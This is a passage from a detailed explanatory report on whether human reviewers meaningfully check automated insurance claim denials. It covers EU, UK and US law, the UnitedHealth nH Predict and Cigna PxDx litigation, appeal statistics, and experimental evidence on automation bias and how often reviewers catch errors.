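A person subject to such a decision also has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

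In a health claim, for example, the insurer might explain that the system predicted 17 days of care because the patient could walk unaided, and would have predicted 25 if the patient could not. If the insurer believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which balances the two sides' interests. This right to an explanation applies mainly to automated decisions, so the insurer has a reason to say that the nurse made the decision.

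#### Symbolic involvement

Uber deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud after software flagged their activity. It said specialist employees had reviewed the cases and made the decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown the employees' involvement to be much more than a symbolic act. The court considered it important that Uber had not spoken with the drivers personally before deactivating their accounts.

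The ruling is useful to claimants because the court did not accept the presence of reviewers as proof that humans made the decision. It does not show that an insurer must always speak to the claimant before deciding. Speaking to a driver accused of fraud may reveal an innocent explanation that is not in the data, but a dispute over whether a treatment meets written criteria may depend entirely on the medical record. Courts elsewhere in Europe do not have to follow the Amsterdam court.

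### The UK's test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under provisions in force since February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person.

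The act also made automated decisions easier to justify. Companies can generally make such decisions if they tell the person affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use health data, so a UK health insurer still benefits if the nurse's involvement counts as meaningful.

The act does not specify how much human involvement is enough, but it lets ministers make regulations about this. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has been revising its guidance to match the new law. Its guidance on AI and data protection calls for reviewers who take an active part, have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and weigh it against all the available data and any other relevant factors. A reviewer who routinely applies the recommendation does not meet that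 standard. The guidance is not law, but it explains what the regulator expects.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate, the overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article generally requires a person to make each decision.

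Like the act's logging duties, these will apply to Annex III uses from December 2, 2027. The insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not mention claims handling, which comes after the sale. In 2021, EU governments considered a draft that included claims assessment, but the final text left it out.

A tool that only recommends whether to pay a claim is therefore not high-risk under this entry, however serious the effect on the patient. It could become high-risk if the insurer also intended to use its output to set individual premiums. A separate entry covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, so it may matter for public health insurance. The European Commission can add uses to Annex III if they meet the act's conditions. Unless it adds claims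 decisions, Article 22 of the GDPR is more useful to someone whose private insurer has denied a claim automatically.

### The nurse's 200 denials under each law

The table applies the main definitions to the nurse's approvals, leaving aside which country or state the patient lives in.

| Law or bill | Do the approvals count? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska's AI clause | Arguably | A person made the final decision, but may have added nothing to it |
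| California and Washington | Only for some patients | The nurse must be qualified for the clinical issue and consider that patient's circumstances |
| Arizona | No | The medical director must review each denial |
| Maryland | Probably not | Existing law generally requires a physician |
| Texas | Disputed | The algorithm may have "partly" made the decision |
| Medicare Advantage | Only for some patients | The nurse needs expertise in the relevant field, and the plan must consider the patient's own condition |
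| Colorado SB 26-189 | Not if the nurse defaults to the output | The reviewer must consider primary evidence |
| Florida HB 527 (not enacted) | Probably not | The reviewer needs claims authority and must analyze each claim independently |
| GDPR and UK law | Probably not, if approval is routine | Authority to change the result is not enough without real consideration |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Does not apply | Annex III does not list claims handling |

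The nurse's power to change any denial might be enough under a law that only bans relying solely on AI, but it does not count in Arizona, and it is only one requirement under Colorado's law and the European rules. None of these laws sets a minimum time per case, so the nurse's pace is not decisive by itself. A nurse might properly confirm in two minutes that a request duplicates one the insurer has already approved, but a two-minute review is much harder to defend when the patient has a 300-page chart.

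If the insurer cut the workload to 20 denials a day, and the nurse read every chart and wrote individual reasons, the nurse's approvals would now probably count as human review under the GDPR and UK law. They would count in California for conditions the nurse is competent to assess. The review would probably satisfy Colorado law if the nurse had the required training and information about the system. The approvals would still not count in Arizona because the nurse is not the medical director, and the dispute in Texas would remain because the algorithm still recommended each denial.

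If the medical director instead approved all 200 a day, the insurer would meet Arizona's requirement for who does the review, but it would still have to explain how the director exercised independent medical judgment in 2.4 minutes per patient.

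## Proving whether a person reviewed an insurer's automated decision

A patient who suspects that a nurse handling 200 denials a day never read their chart has to prove it mostly from the insurer's records. The denial letter may include a clinician's name and reasons, but software can supply both. Before suing, the patient can usually get only their own claim file. Records of other patients' claims, which can show how the nurse normally worked, are generally available only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

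### What to request

| Request | What it can show | Why it may not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Whether the reviewer opened the file before deciding | The reviewer may have read a copy in another program |
| Time per file | Whether there was time to read what the decision required | A file can be open on the screen while nobody reads it, and some denials need only a minute |
| Pages opened | Which evidence the reviewer could have seen | One page may contain the decisive fact |
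| Override rates by reviewer | Whether anyone departs from the software, and whether reviewers with similar files differ | A low rate could mean that the software is usually right |
| Productivity targets | How many files the insurer expected each day, and whether pay depended on it | Staff may have ignored the target |
| Instructions on departing from the algorithm | Whether a reviewer needed permission to disagree, or risked discipline | Practice may differ from the written policy |
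| Reasons given | Whether the reviewer cited facts found only in the chart, or the same sentences appear in every file | A standard paragraph can be accurate, and a language model can write reasons that look individual |
| Vendor contracts | Whether the vendor promised savings or shorter stays, and which logs it keeps | The insurer may not have passed those goals on to its reviewers |

Override rates, accuracy checks and review-time logs are much more useful together. Suppose a nurse handled 4,000 recommended denials in 20 working days and changed two of them, an override rate of 0.05%. That rate proves little by itself. But if independent doctors checked a random sample of the recommendations and found 5% of the sample wrong, about 200 of the 4,000 were probably wrong, and the nurse corrected two at most. If the logs also show that the nurse spent about two minutes on both a three-page file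 and a 300-page one, the insurer can hardly argue that the nurse gave difficult cases more attention.

### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

The most detailed ruling on such requests comes from a proposed class action in federal court in Minnesota. Members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans and the estates of deceased members sued in November 2023 over nH Predict, software that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses for patients in skilled nursing facilities after a hospital stay.

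The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors. It describes nH Predict as software that predicts how long a patient will need care by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. The plaintiffs also allege that employees had to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that the company disciplined or fired those who did not. For a 20-day prediction, 1% is less than five hours. A target that tight would leave almost no room for judgment if it applied to each patient, but somewhat more if it applied to an employee's average. The complaint takes the target from a STAT news report, and nobody has proved it in court.

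UnitedHealth denies these allegations and admits little. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits that it bought naviHealth for $2.5 billion in 2020 and that the plaintiffs received documents describing their coverage. It also admits that Gene Lokken entered hospital in May 2022, that medical records show a fractured leg and ankle, and that it did not cover the services he received after the denial.

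The company's sworn evidence is more informative. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but not deny it. The company says about 122 doctors, called medical directors, make every denial individually, without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators do use the software to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs care, but the company says their clinical judgment determines the dates.

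Software can influence a denial through the timing of reviews, even if the doctor never sees its prediction. If nH Predict estimates a stay of 17 days, the coordinator might review the case on day 15 and refer it to a doctor. With an estimate of 25 days, that review might not happen for another week. A claimant should therefore request the schedule of reviews as well as the doctor's records.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act displaces them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) quotes UnitedHealth's promise in its coverage documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive". The judge called this a matter of "basic contract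 principles", according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. He did not decide whether the company had kept the promise.

UnitedHealth then asked to split discovery into two stages, with the first limited to whether nH Predict had replaced its doctors. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025. The plaintiffs later asked her to compel the company to produce more, and she granted part of that request on March 9, 2026. The table summarises *Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

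| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | The judge refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Policies and training for skilled nursing claims since January 2017; all documents discussing or analyzing nH Predict | Records about other kinds of facility; documents on compliance with general medical standards |
| Design | How nH Predict works, its goals, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and who developed it | Its data, rules, source code and medical guidelines |
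| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on projected savings | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Records of government investigations into nH Predict or other AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline records of coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations, since November 2017 | The same records for all naviHealth employees |
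| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| People | Contact details of staff who helped decide to end coverage for 300 class members; names of everyone who trained reviewers to use nH Predict | Names for the whole class |

UnitedHealth had objected to producing anything from before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict for its own plans. The judge disagreed because the plaintiffs need the earlier records to see what changed. For example, if coordinators began mentioning predicted days in their evaluations only after July 2019, that would support the plaintiffs' account of the target.

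The order does not mention access logs, time per file or pages opened, so a claimant in another case should request them explicitly. It also doesn't specify how to choose the 300 members. If the plaintiffs picked the worst cases, the results would describe only those cases. If the members were chosen at random and doctors had opened the full chart for 30 of them, the share for the whole class would probably be between 7% and 14%.

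The National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) argues that the order's principles apply to all types of insurance. That is plausible for bad-faith claims, where the insurer's process is in dispute. It is less clear for an ordinary contract claim under a homeowners policy, because *Lokken* depends on a written promise about who decides.

Hilton reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that UnitedHealth got an extension to April 29 to produce the documents. It got another in May. In September 2026, the judge moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence to October 14. At that point, no court had certified the class or decided whether nH Predict replaced the doctors' judgment.

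### How insurers answer

Insurers often object first that the requested evidence is irrelevant. UnitedHealth argued that nH Predict's design was irrelevant because only doctors deny care. The judge said that whether the software makes coverage decisions should be decided later in the case. This seems right, because otherwise an insurer could avoid discovery by denying the allegation. But she rejected the request about other kinds of facility, because UnitedHealth had sworn that it does not use nH Predict there and the plaintiffs had no evidence that it does. A contrary statement from a former employee might have changed that result.

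The burden of discovery is a better objection, particularly in small cases. By February 2026, UnitedHealth had searched 16 people's files, found 37,749 documents to review and produced more than 5,500. It said that naming everyone who had helped decide to end coverage would mean listing thousands of current and former employees, so the judge settled on 300 patients. A patient suing alone over a few thousand dollars would probably get less discovery, because courts weigh its cost against the amount at stake. But the log for that patient's own file should still be easy to produce.

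An insurer has a poor case for withholding an access log as a trade secret, since the time a nurse opened a chart reveals almost nothing about how the model works. In *Lokken*, the judge denied the request for source code because she thought it irrelevant to the contract claims. According to Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, lawyers for policyholders still recommend asking for training data, and argue that software designed to optimise payouts may support a bad-faith claim. Training data could help show what the software was designed to do, but not whether anyone read a particular file.

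State Farm has had more success resisting discovery. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, Black homeowners allege that the insurer's algorithms flag their claims for more scrutiny than white homeowners' claims, according to *State Farm Algorithm Bias Lawsuit*, a page from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight. Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) reports that in September 2023 a federal judge in Illinois found that the plaintiffs had "plausibly" connected State Farm's policy to statistical racial disparities, but dismissed some of their legal claims. In January 2025, the court granted State Farm a protective order and denied the plaintiffs' motion to compel discovery, according to Haska and Younas's summary, *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. Discovery was still under way in February 2026, and no court had decided whether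 the algorithms discriminate.

*Huskey* requires different evidence because the homeowners complain of too much scrutiny. State Farm could lose even if it proved that an adjuster studied every flagged claim. The plaintiffs mainly need to know how often the software flagged each group's claims and what happened to those claims afterwards.

Insurers also argue that a simple case needs little time. That can be true, and it is central to the dispute over Cigna's reviews.

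### The 1.2-second reviews at Cigna

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported, citing company documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which checks whether a treatment's code matches a diagnosis for which Cigna covers that treatment.

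In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in July 2023, patients allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It has also said publicly that these reviews take place after treatment, so they affect payment and not access to care. Cigna did not give a different average review time in any of these replies.

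An average does not reveal how long any one review took, but a very low average limits how many could have been long. If the doctors spent 100 hours in total, they could have given a full minute to at most 6,000 of the 300,000 claims, or 2%, even if they spent no time at all on the others. In general:

Largest possible share of claims that received at least *t* seconds = 1.2 / *t*

At most 0.4% of the claims could have had a five-minute review. If the figure is right, it is therefore strong evidence that, for nearly all of these claims, the doctors did not read the medical records. The nurse's average of 2.4 minutes is much weaker evidence, because the nurse could have spent one minute on each of 190 files and 29 minutes on each of the other ten.

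The calculation depends on what Cigna's system timed. If a doctor studied a list of 50 claims for a minute and rejected them all with one click, the average would be 1.2 seconds per claim. A minute is far too short to open 50 charts, but the doctor would have looked at the list. The timing might also leave out work the doctor did in another program. The patients' lawyers therefore need the original timestamps and the number of claims in each batch.

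The figure also doesn't show that the denials were wrong. If a plan covers a test only for listed diagnoses and the claim gives a different one, a reviewer can see the mismatch almost immediately. But the treating doctor's office may have entered the wrong code, and a reviewing doctor who looks only at codes would miss the error. An insurer that says no medical judgment was needed has to explain any letter or policy that attributes the decision to a doctor's medical judgment.

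In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*. He allowed them to amend those claims. Courthouse News reports that he also dismissed three of the six plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not processed their claims. A claimant should therefore first ask for the record showing that the software handled their claim.

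Other claims, including one under ERISA, went ahead. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Minute Order* (2026) set a deadline of October 15, 2026 for the plaintiffs to seek class certification. In August, the two remaining plaintiffs and Cigna asked for more time. The court had not ruled on whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

### The 90% reversal rate

The *Lokken* plaintiffs say UnitedHealth knows that nH Predict "has a 90% error rate". They infer this rate from their allegation that patients overturn more than 90% of the denials they appeal. They make that allegation "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but cannot yet prove it. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth denies both allegations and says the 90% figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market.

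The complaint takes the 0.2% figure from a study by KFF, a health policy research group. The figure is for plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021, not Medicare Advantage plans. Marketplace plans mostly cover people under 65.

Even if both numbers were right for UnitedHealth, they would be very weak evidence of how often its denials are wrong. Of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. If every appeal reached the right result, 180 of those denials would be wrong and 20 right, but nobody would have checked the other 99,800. The error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong. The table shows two invented insurers with the same appeal figures.

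| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong denials | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Wrong denials that patients appealed | 180 | 180 |
| Correct denials that patients appealed | 20 | 20 |
| Reversal rate on appeal | 90% | 90% |
| True error rate | 2% | 40% |

Patients and their doctors choose which denials to appeal, so appealed cases are a selected sample. They are more likely to appeal when the evidence is good, the bill is large or a relative can do the paperwork. If people mostly appeal strong cases, the reversal rate overstates the error rate among all denials. But someone recovering from a stroke may be too ill to contest a plainly wrong denial, so many errors may never reach an appeal.

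A reversal also doesn't prove that the software erred or that nobody reviewed the file. The patient may have sent new records with the appeal, or two careful doctors may have disagreed. A high reversal rate doesn't distinguish a doctor who never read the charts from one who read them all and applied too strict a standard.

KFF's figures for Medicare Advantage itself narrow the range somewhat. In 2023, people appealed 11.7% of prior-authorization denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed. If every reversal corrected an error, between 9.6% and 97.9% of the denials were wrong.

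A random sample of all denials avoids this problem. In 2022, the inspector general of the federal health department published a review of a random sample of prior-authorization denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. The inspector general estimated that 13% of such denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Those denials predate UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict for its own plans, so the review did not test the software, but the *Lokken* plaintiffs could have doctors review a random sample of later denials in the same way.

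### The Senate investigation

In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS handled post-acute care in Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for such care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was about nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

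Judge Elkins wrote in her discovery order that the report "confirmed" that denials of post-acute claims more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict. She cited it to explain why earlier documents were relevant, but did not find that the software had caused the increase. UnitedHealth pointed out that the report also covers other tools, including one for automatic approvals and a proposed one to flag denials that patients were likely to appeal. Insurers relaxed some approval rules early in the pandemic, which may have made the 2020 denial rate unusually low.

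The increase is a good reason to examine how UnitedHealth made these decisions, but a higher denial rate doesn't show that more denials were wrong or that doctors stopped reading files. At trial, the company could also object that a report by one political party's staff is too partisan to be reliable evidence. No later official finding appears to establish how long UnitedHealth's doctors spent on each file or how often they departed from nH Predict.

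### Whether missing review wins the case

*Lokken* and much of *Barrows v. Humana*, a similar case in Kentucky, depend on the argument that an insurer breaks its contract if it promises a doctor's decision but lets software decide, even if the doctor would have reached the same result. The *Barrows* plaintiffs allege that Humana used an AI model to decide on coverage despite a promise to work with their doctors. They conceded that federal law displaces three of their claims, according to Humana's *Defendant's Post-Argument Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Mealey's (2025) reports that the judge let other claims proceed in August 2025 because they largely concern whether the contract permits AI in claims review. The parties filed a discovery plan that September, and the court does not seem to have ruled since on whether Humana broke its promise.

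Proving the breach may be easier than proving a loss, because a patient whose claim was correctly denied was not entitled to the benefit. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the *Lokken* plaintiffs try to avoid this difficulty by arguing that every member overpaid, because part of the premium was for a human review they did not get. They would still have to show how much of the premium paid for that review, and many Medicare Advantage members pay no premium beyond the standard Medicare one.

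UnitedHealth has responded by invoking the filed-rate doctrine, which stops customers from challenging in court a price that a company has filed with a regulator. In September 2026, the judge allowed the company to add this defence, over the plaintiffs' objection that it came too late, but did not decide whether the doctrine applies.

Homeowners and car policies rarely promise that a person will decide the claim. If an engineer confirms that wear caused all the damage to the tile roof, the owner loses the contract claim even if nobody looked at the photographs before the denial. A federal appeals court took a similar approach to State Farm's valuations of written-off cars. In April 2026, it voted 10–7 to undo a class action for the owners of 90,000 vehicles, because State Farm was entitled to show that it had paid individual owners a fair price, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Wins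 Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action* (2026). Even if owners prove a flaw in the insurer's method, each owner may still have to prove that it cost them money.

A lack of human review is more useful to the policyholder in a bad-faith claim. An insurer that denied the claim without looking at the evidence was arguably reckless, which can satisfy one part of Pennsylvania's test for bad faith. But if the denial was correct, the file probably contained a reasonable basis for it, which would defeat the bad-faith claim even if no one had read the file. California courts generally reject bad-faith claims when the insurer owed no benefits. Washington's supreme court has allowed a claim for a bad-faith investigation even when the policy didn't cover the loss, but the policyholder can recover only for harm the investigation caused.

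Human review probably matters most when the denial was wrong but the evidence could have supported either decision. Suppose hail cracked the roof tiles, but some of the cracks looked like wear. An adjuster who inspected them and recorded why they looked old can argue that the mistake was reasonable. An adjuster who copied the classifier's label into the denial letter cannot point to their own judgment, and would have to defend trusting software that nobody had tested on tile.

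## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

A nurse can miss an AI error even when the insurer can prove that the nurse opened the chart, spent ten minutes on it and had the authority to reverse the denial. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer detects and corrects. The override rate, which is the share of all outputs that a reviewer changes, is easier for insurers to measure but much less informative.

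One cause of missed errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An adjuster might deny a claim because the software labelled cracks in a roof as wear, despite fresh dents in the gutters, or might never look at the roof's north slope because the software flagged nothing there. Some people have the opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion, and override good recommendations because they distrust the software. Reviewers also miss some errors because they are hard to see, whether a person or software made them.

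### How to tell checking from agreement

Researchers can plant errors to test whether reviewers check AI outputs or simply agree with them. They take cases with known answers, make some of the AI outputs wrong, and randomly assign reviewers to see the outputs or work without them.

The group without AI is necessary because people make some of the same mistakes unaided. If 40% of nurses accept the software's wrong recommendation to deny a claim, but 30% of nurses who never saw the recommendation also deny it, the software accounts for only 10 of the 40 percentage points. Alternatively, each reviewer can record an answer, then see the AI's answer and decide whether to change their own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that this works only where the two answers differ. If the reviewer already agreed with the AI, nobody can tell whether they relied on it.

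Researchers also need to count the right outputs that reviewers change to wrong ones. Otherwise, a nurse who reversed every denial would appear perfect, having caught every error.

The override rate mixes these two counts:

Override rate = (share of outputs that are wrong × catch rate) + (share that are right × share of right outputs changed)

The table shows two invented reviewers who each handle 10,000 outputs and have the same override rate.

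| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 180 | 100 |
| Right outputs changed | 10 | 90 |
| Override rate | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 900 |

Reviewer A rarely overrides the tool because the tool is rarely wrong. A low override rate therefore does not by itself prove rubber-stamping (approving output without checking its substance).

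### Physicians given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

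Physicians who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The effect on those who read the faulty advice may therefore have been larger.

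The trial is good evidence that wrong AI advice harms trained doctors' work even when they are free to ignore it. It does not measure how often doctors catch AI errors, because the comparison group received correct advice and no group worked without AI. Part of the 14-point gap may come from the correct advice helping the comparison group.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by having physicians answer first. They built a system called CORA, which retrieves medical sources and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They then saw CORA's answers, judged whether the citations supported them, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

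In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of those 48 (65%). Physicians did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign how convincing the citations were. A physician inclined to accept an answer may have been more willing to see support for it. Trusting the citations was also reasonable, since CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated it found support, and on 66% of the others. But the result is a warning for insurers whose software links each sentence of a medical summary to a page of the chart. A reviewer who clicks the link and finds a page on the right subject may stop there, even if the page doesn't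 support the summary.

### Planted errors in office work

Reviewing a claim file is probably more like checking a budget than diagnosing a rash. *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which managers in finance and human resources had 20 minutes to review up to five budgets or job descriptions that contained planted errors. The documents were identical, but the researchers told some managers that an AI tool had drafted them, others that an "AI employee" had, and the rest that a human employee had.

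In the comparison group, managers believed an AI tool had written the drafts. Those who submitted their reviews caught about 42% of the errors, and about 71% of the passages they flagged were errors. Managers who believed a human colleague had written the drafts did about equally well, so automation bias can't explain most of the missed errors. An insurer could fairly argue from this that human drafts also need checking, but it would be harder to argue that a manager's signature means a document is correct.

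Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found that labelling a grade as AI-generated had an effect, but only for one kind of error. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10. A list stated which of the five answers were right, so the teachers could easily work out the fair grade, which was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers randomly attributed the grade of 5 to an AI system or to a human colleague.

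When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave grades that were, on average, 1.4 points away from the fair one. The researchers estimate that the AI label increased this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference. If claims reviewers behave similarly, they will be more likely to let an AI error stand when it hurts the claimant. The experiment can't show that they do, because each teacher graded a single invented exercise and had no financial interest in a low mark.

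In two experiments, some auditors discounted sound advice that was supported by AI. In one, a valuation specialist told auditors that a client's proposed discount rate was aggressive. The researchers kept the advice the same but varied how much the specialist had relied on AI (Illinois CPA Society, 2026). Auditors who had first been asked to write about their weakest skills tended to discount the advice that relied more on AI. Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois business school, describes this as a defensive reaction to a threat to the auditors' confidence in their AI skills. An experienced adjuster who feels threatened by new software might similarly reject a correct estimate, which would raise the override rate without catching any errors.

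There seems to be no comparable trial with practising lawyers, but their mistakes leave a public record. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown every year. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the limits of human review, describes a case in which neither the lawyer who filed invented legal authorities nor the trial court caught them. The court relied on them in an order that an appeals court later vacated. These cases show that checks can fail, but not how often, because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers caught before filing.

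### Claims staff

No independent study appears to have measured how many AI errors insurance claims reviewers catch, and insurers do not seem to publish such figures. The available evidence is mostly anecdote and opinion. WIRED's *You Know Who Really Hates AI* (2026) gives one such account, from an interview with Ahmad Jackson, a former adjuster at a major insurer that had started using AI to take first reports of losses. Jackson said he found hallucinations in the claim summaries and unknowingly passed some on to claimants and their lawyers, who were furious.

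TechSpot reports that 98% of the reviews on the employment site Glassdoor in which claims adjusters mentioned AI were negative. People who post such reviews are not a random sample, and disliking a tool doesn't mean someone checks its output well. Insurance Thought Leadership's *The Claims Industry's AI Trust Paradox* covers a survey of claims professionals' views on human oversight. The survey did not test how well they review AI output, and Wisedocs, which commissioned it, has a commercial interest in the subject.

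The closest trial may be one with public benefits caseworkers, who also apply written rules to individual files. According to *Due Process on Hold* (2026), it found that a chatbot can help caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbot is accurate. This finding does not cover what caseworkers do when the chatbot is wrong.

An insurer could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by giving them a few hundred old files with some errors planted in them. If it has never done so, it has little basis for telling a court that its reviewers reliably catch the software's mistakes.

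### When adding a reviewer makes results worse

The best-known experiment on automation bias is a 2023 mammogram study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes it in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. With each mammogram, they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI system but that the researchers had written. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

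| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. But these figures don't measure how often they would have been right without a suggestion, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to bad advice.

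A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Medical Economics reports that where AI alone outperformed people, adding a person to check its work made the results significantly worse than leaving the AI unsupervised. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that reached a similar conclusion about physicians.

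A reviewer can make an accurate tool worse by changing answers that were right. Suppose a tool is wrong on 20 of 1,000 claims. A reviewer who corrects half of those errors but also spoils 2% of the 980 right answers removes 10 errors and adds about 20. In general, the review reduces the number of errors only if:

Share of right outputs changed < (share of outputs that are wrong × catch rate) / share that are right

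If a reviewer corrects half of this tool's errors, the review does more harm than good once the reviewer also changes more than about 1% of its correct answers. This calculation counts every error equally. But a law that lets a reviewer reverse only denials allows some unnecessary payments in order to prevent some wrongful denials, which may be a sensible trade.

In experiments with real AI predictions, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that the predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves, so they counted some of the same evidence twice. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had just seen the AI give ten correct answers in a row, which may partly explain why they trusted it much more.

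### Evidence from real decisions

Reviewers have done better in some real workplaces. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare hotline staff decide whether to investigate each report of possible abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that a fault had made the software calculate some scores from wrong data, such as zeros where a family's records should have been counted.

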